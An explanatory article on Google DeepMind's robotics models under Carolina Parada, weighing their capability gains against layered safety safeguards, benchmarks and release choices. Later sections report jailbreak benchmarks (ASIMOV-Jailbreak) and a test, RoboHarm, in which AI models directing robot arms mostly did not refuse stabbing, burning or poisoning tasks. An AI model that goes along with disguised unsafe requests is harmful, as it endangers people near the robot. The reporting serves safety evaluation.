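Adapting to a new robot body has become much easier since Parada first discussed it, at least for machines with two arms. Planning a long task has also become much easier. In June 2025, Ars Technica expected making a sandwich to be too hard for the On-Device model because of the reasoning needed to put the bread in the right place. A year later, robots that used a separate ER model for planning were working through tasks that took several minutes.

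To measure how much of the remaining difficulty lies in planning and how much in movement, Google DeepMind had ER 2 direct a robot running a VLA, and then a person steering a robot by remote control. The tasks succeeded 60% of the time with the VLA and 74% with the person, Utomo reports. The previous ER model, released in April 2026, had managed 48.6% and 63.6%. Replacing the VLA with a human operator removed only about a third of the failures. Some of the rest may come from the remote controls, which are clumsier than a person's own hands, but planning is probably still a larger obstacle than the videos of robots' fumbling fingers suggest.

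Robots also still have difficulty noticing mistakes. Parada called ER 2 "a step change in progress understanding", and it beat every other model in the comparison at judging from video which of five stages a task had reached, but it was right only 57.4% of the time. A robot that often misjudges its progress will sometimes repeat a step it has completed or move on from one that failed.

The need for real data has probably shrunk the least. Parada made her remark about complex dexterous behaviour in June 2025 and doesn't withdraw it in her July 2026 article. Apptronik's plans also suggest that real data is still needed. Utomo describes Apollo 2, the humanoid in most of these tests, as a platform for collecting data. Apptronik intends to sell Apollo 3 instead, but had not announced a release date as of August 2026.

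## How does she weigh progress against safety?

Parada usually treats safety as part of what makes a robot useful and rarely as a reason to slow down. Before the first launch in March 2025, she told reporters that useful robots must understand people and their surroundings and then "take safe action in a way that is general, interactive and dexterous", according to Axios' *Google looks to give AI its arms and legs* (2025). By July 2026 her team's robots could walk around a room, and she told WIRED that the safety question was "even more pressing" because robots would face many more situations and "a lot of uncertainty".

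Her clearest account of how a robot stays safe is in *Google’s new robotics AI can run without the cloud*, from June 2025, where she described three layers. At the top, a model is "reasoning about what is safe to do, period". It communicates with a vision-language-action model (VLA), which "actually produces options" for movement. The VLA then calls a low-level controller, which typically limits how hard and how fast the arm can move.

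### One request, layer by layer

Suppose someone asks a kitchen robot to hand a mug of hot coffee to a small child.

The reasoning model is the layer most likely to catch the problem. It can identify the steam and the child in the camera image, infer that the coffee could scald, and refuse or suggest waiting. It may miss the danger if a lid hides the steam, or if the user says the coffee is cold when it isn't.

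If the request gets through, the VLA receives an instruction such as "hand the mug to the person on the left". A good VLA will keep the mug upright, which prevents one kind of accident. But Parada doesn't describe the VLA as a check on whether the robot should do the task at all.

The low-level controller can keep the arm from swinging into the child at full speed or pressing too hard. But it has no information about coffee or children, so it would not stop the robot from slowly and gently handing the child the coffee.

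Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where every slice has holes but a stack of them stops most accidents. The comparison works best when several layers can catch the same hazard. If three layers each independently missed a tenth of hazards, only one in a thousand would get through. With the hot coffee, two of the three layers offer almost no protection, so the robot's safety depends almost entirely on its reasoning model.

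The reasoning model is less useful against sudden dangers. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) showed AI models short videos of accidents and asked for the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by about 0.75 seconds on average, long enough for a walking adult to cover roughly a metre. If the child runs into the path of the arm, the force and speed limits matter more than the model's reasoning.

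In her July 2026 launch article, Parada wrote that the newer ER 2 can detect people nearby and safely stop the robot if someone comes too close. That would help protect the child from the arm. But a robot that always stops near people can't hand them anything, so its designers have to decide how close is too close for each job. On a page about the earlier 1.5 models, Google DeepMind also cautions that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system" and that users are responsible for safe use.

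### Semantic safety and robot constitutions

The coffee is a problem of semantic safety, where the danger depends on what things are and mean. Robot safety research used to be mostly about collisions. A household robot would also need common sense, which nobody could fully write down as rules in advance. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives examples: a soft toy doesn't belong on a hot stove, and a person with a nut allergy shouldn't get peanuts.

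These researchers, all at Google DeepMind, built a benchmark called ASIMOV to measure how well AI models make such judgements. They started with pictures of ordinary homes and offices. One model suggested a dangerous addition, such as a small child beside the robot, and an image generator added it to the picture. The first model then wrote instructions for the robot, some harmless and some not. Other questions came from American hospital reports of injuries, and a third group posed ethical dilemmas, many from science fiction. People labelled a sample of the instructions as desirable or undesirable, and a model's score was how often its answers matched their labels.

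The team also tested robot constitutions, which are lists of plain-language rules placed in the model's prompt ahead of each request. Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics are a short example. The researchers had a model use the imagined accidents to write much more specific rules, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". They then had it look for situations where a rule would give the wrong answer, and amend the rule. The best of these constitutions brought agreement with people to 84.3%, higher than with human-written constitutions or none.

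The result supports Parada's top layer, since written rules improved a model's judgement and people can read and change them. But the model still disagreed with people on about one instruction in six. Some of those disagreements may have been harmless, because an instruction could count as "undesirable" without being dangerous. Sermanet and colleagues warned that a constitution is not enough if somebody can tamper with the rest of the system. They proposed a separate "safety brain" to check every instruction before it reached the robot's body, but had not built one.

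A harder version of the benchmark, from September 2025, showed that models were better at describing danger than avoiding it. Jindal and colleagues found that the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic named the most likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time, on average. The researchers then gave models a picture and a physical limit, such as the heaviest object the robot could lift, and asked them to point to suitable objects. Even the best model broke the limit 38.6% of the time. Ken Goldberg's doubt about robot skill seems to apply to safety too, because a model can learn from text that heavy boxes are dangerous without being able to identify which box is heavy.

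Those were general models from over a year ago. Parada says ER 2 is her team's safest robotics model so far at following such limits. The team released it with ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark of how the reasoning model behaves while directing a robot. It tests whether the model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when unsure. These tasks are closer to the top layer's job than answering questions about pictures.

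### Who gets which model

Google DeepMind has released its reasoning models (ER) more widely than its movement models (VLAs). The Verge reported that in March 2025 the first ER model went only to "trusted testers", including Boston Dynamics and Agility Robotics. Google DeepMind has since given developers access to the later ER models, but has limited the VLAs to selected partners.

This looks like caution, since a bad plan does no harm until something carries it out. But safety is probably only part of the explanation. A VLA is much harder to support than a chatbot because it may need adapting to each robot, and Google has a commercial reason to share its best one only with partners. The division also doesn't cleanly separate safe models from dangerous ones, because an ER model can control a robot by writing code.

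Restricting the VLAs also makes it harder for outsiders to check them. In September 2026 a group called Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test in which three AI models controlling pairs of real robot arms were told to do five hazardous tasks. According to *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026), the models explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If Robocurve divided the trials evenly, that model refused that task every time, and there were only two refusals in the other 280 trials.

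None of the three models was Gemini, so the test isn't direct evidence about Parada's robots. Even when a model didn't refuse, the robot may have failed at the task. But the result is a good argument for her bottom layer, because limits on force and speed still work when a model fails to refuse.

### The on-device model

Gemini Robotics On-Device, released in June 2025, the same month she gave her account, is the release that fits it worst. It was only a VLA, with no reasoning layer, and developers had to supply the low-level controller for their own robot. A tester who typed in the coffee request would have had no model checking whether it was a good idea, unless the tester had added one.

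In the launch article, Parada recommended that developers connect the robot to Google's Live API, which screens requests for semantic safety, and put a safety-critical controller underneath. She also recommended that they test the whole system on the ASIMOV benchmark and try to make it misbehave at every level.

There was a reasonable case for the release. A robot that depends on the cloud is a hazard too if it loses its connection while holding something hot. Keeping camera images on the robot also protects privacy, for example in a hospital. Parada told The Verge to think of the model as a "starter model" or one for places with poor connectivity. Google gave it only to selected testers, many of whom presumably had engineers and laboratories, and wanted to learn from them how people used it and what went wrong. It's better to find faults that way than after a wide release.

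The case against it starts with her first recommendation. The Live API is an online service, so a robot in a basement with no signal can't use it. So the people with the best reason to choose the on-device model were the least able to add the safety layer Google recommended. They could write their own, but Sermanet and colleagues had warned three months earlier that small, fast models for robots "may well lack sufficient safety expertise". Jindal and colleagues later found that smaller models generally did worse on safety questions. GPT-5-mini, for example, scored 20% lower than the full GPT-5 at recognising likely injuries.

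It was also the first of the team's VLAs that developers could retrain. A small set of demonstrations could train it to do something dangerous as easily as something useful, and there would be no reasoning model to block the dangerous behavior.

The release seems defensible for a small group of experts working in laboratories, where somebody can stand by an emergency stop button. It would be much harder to defend for homes or small businesses. Google DeepMind may have agreed, since it still limited the second on-device model to early-access partners in July 2026.

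### The November 2026 results

Parada introduced Gemini Robotics 2.5 as an advance in safety as well as in dexterity and reliability. Google DeepMind released another benchmark alongside it, ASIMOV-Jailbreak. A jailbreak is a request worded to get an AI model to do something it should refuse. According to 凤凰网, the benchmark has several hundred prompts that disguise unsafe requests as normal ones, covering dozens of kinds of situations. Anyone can use it, which should make companies' models easier to compare.

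At the launch, Google said that Gemini 4 Argon, another of its models, resisted 99.5% of jailbreaks, compared with 82% for ER 2. Neither score is for Gemini Robotics 2.5. It's also unclear which test produced them. 凤凰网 presents both as results on the new benchmark, but EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) says Google did not identify the 99.5% as one.

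These are absolute rates, unlike the gains in task success that Google reported for the new VLA. If the two scores are comparable, the success rate of jailbreaks fell from 18% to 0.5%. This improvement may not have reached the robots at Mercedes-Benz, which used an ER model for planning. If that model was ER 2, the 82% score applies to them.

A fixed list of prompts is also easier to resist than a determined person, who can keep rewording a request. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of working, someone who made about 140 attempts would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

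Most factory accidents have nothing to do with jailbreaks. A worker reaches into the bin at the wrong moment, or someone leaves a pallet where the robot usually walks. According to EconoTimes, Google described the benchmark as a test of jailbreak resistance, not a broad measure of robot safety. An employer deciding whether a robot is safe to work beside would want to know how often it injures people, or nearly does, over thousands of hours on a busy floor. The published results of the Mercedes-Benz trials include a success rate but no record of injuries or near misses.

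### What would make her wait?

In her June 2025 and July 2026 launch articles, and in her remarks to Ars Technica, The Verge and WIRED, Parada doesn't name a safety condition that would delay a release or deployment. She comes closest when she describes Google DeepMind's internal review, in which one team studies the likely effects of each model and a Responsibility and Safety Council reviews that work and gives feedback. She doesn't say whether the council can stop a release, or what would lead it to do so.

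Google DeepMind could tie deployment to her team's benchmarks, for example by promising to keep its VLAs out of homes until the reasoning model refuses a stated share of unsafe actions on ASIMOV-Agentic. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether safety concerns have ever changed the schedule. They may have, since the VLAs were still restricted 16 months after the first one appeared.

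Google was similarly unspecific about military use. Axios reported that when reporters asked about it in March 2025, the company stressed that it was building for general-purpose use and not for the military market. Axios attributes the answer to Google, not to Parada. This describes Google's intent but doesn't rule out military customers, since a robot that can carry parts around a car factory could do the same in an arms depot.

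### Do safety and capability advance together?

Parada credits ER 2's safety gains to "enhanced embodied reasoning", the same ability that makes the robot more useful. A model that is better at finding a mug on a crowded table should also be better at noticing the child next to it. Some evidence supports this view. Jindal and colleagues found that larger models generally recognised danger better than smaller ones, and that all the models did better with more time to reason.

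More capable robots have more chances to do harm. A robot that can only stack blocks needs no rule about handling hot coffee. Parada told WIRED that her team's goal is a robot that can "do anything that a human can", which includes everything dangerous that people do. If accidents per task fell by half while robots did ten times as many tasks, there would be five times as many accidents. Society might accept that if people doing the same work would have had more accidents, but nobody yet has the figures to make the comparison.

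Her view also fits the reasoning model much better than the VLA. Better reasoning can make a robot both safer and more useful, but better hand control makes it equally good at helpful and harmful tasks. The on-device release showed that a company can ship better hand control without better reasoning. In September 2025, Jindal and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's robotics group, wrote that AI safety research had "arguably lagged behind" the rapid growth in what models can do.
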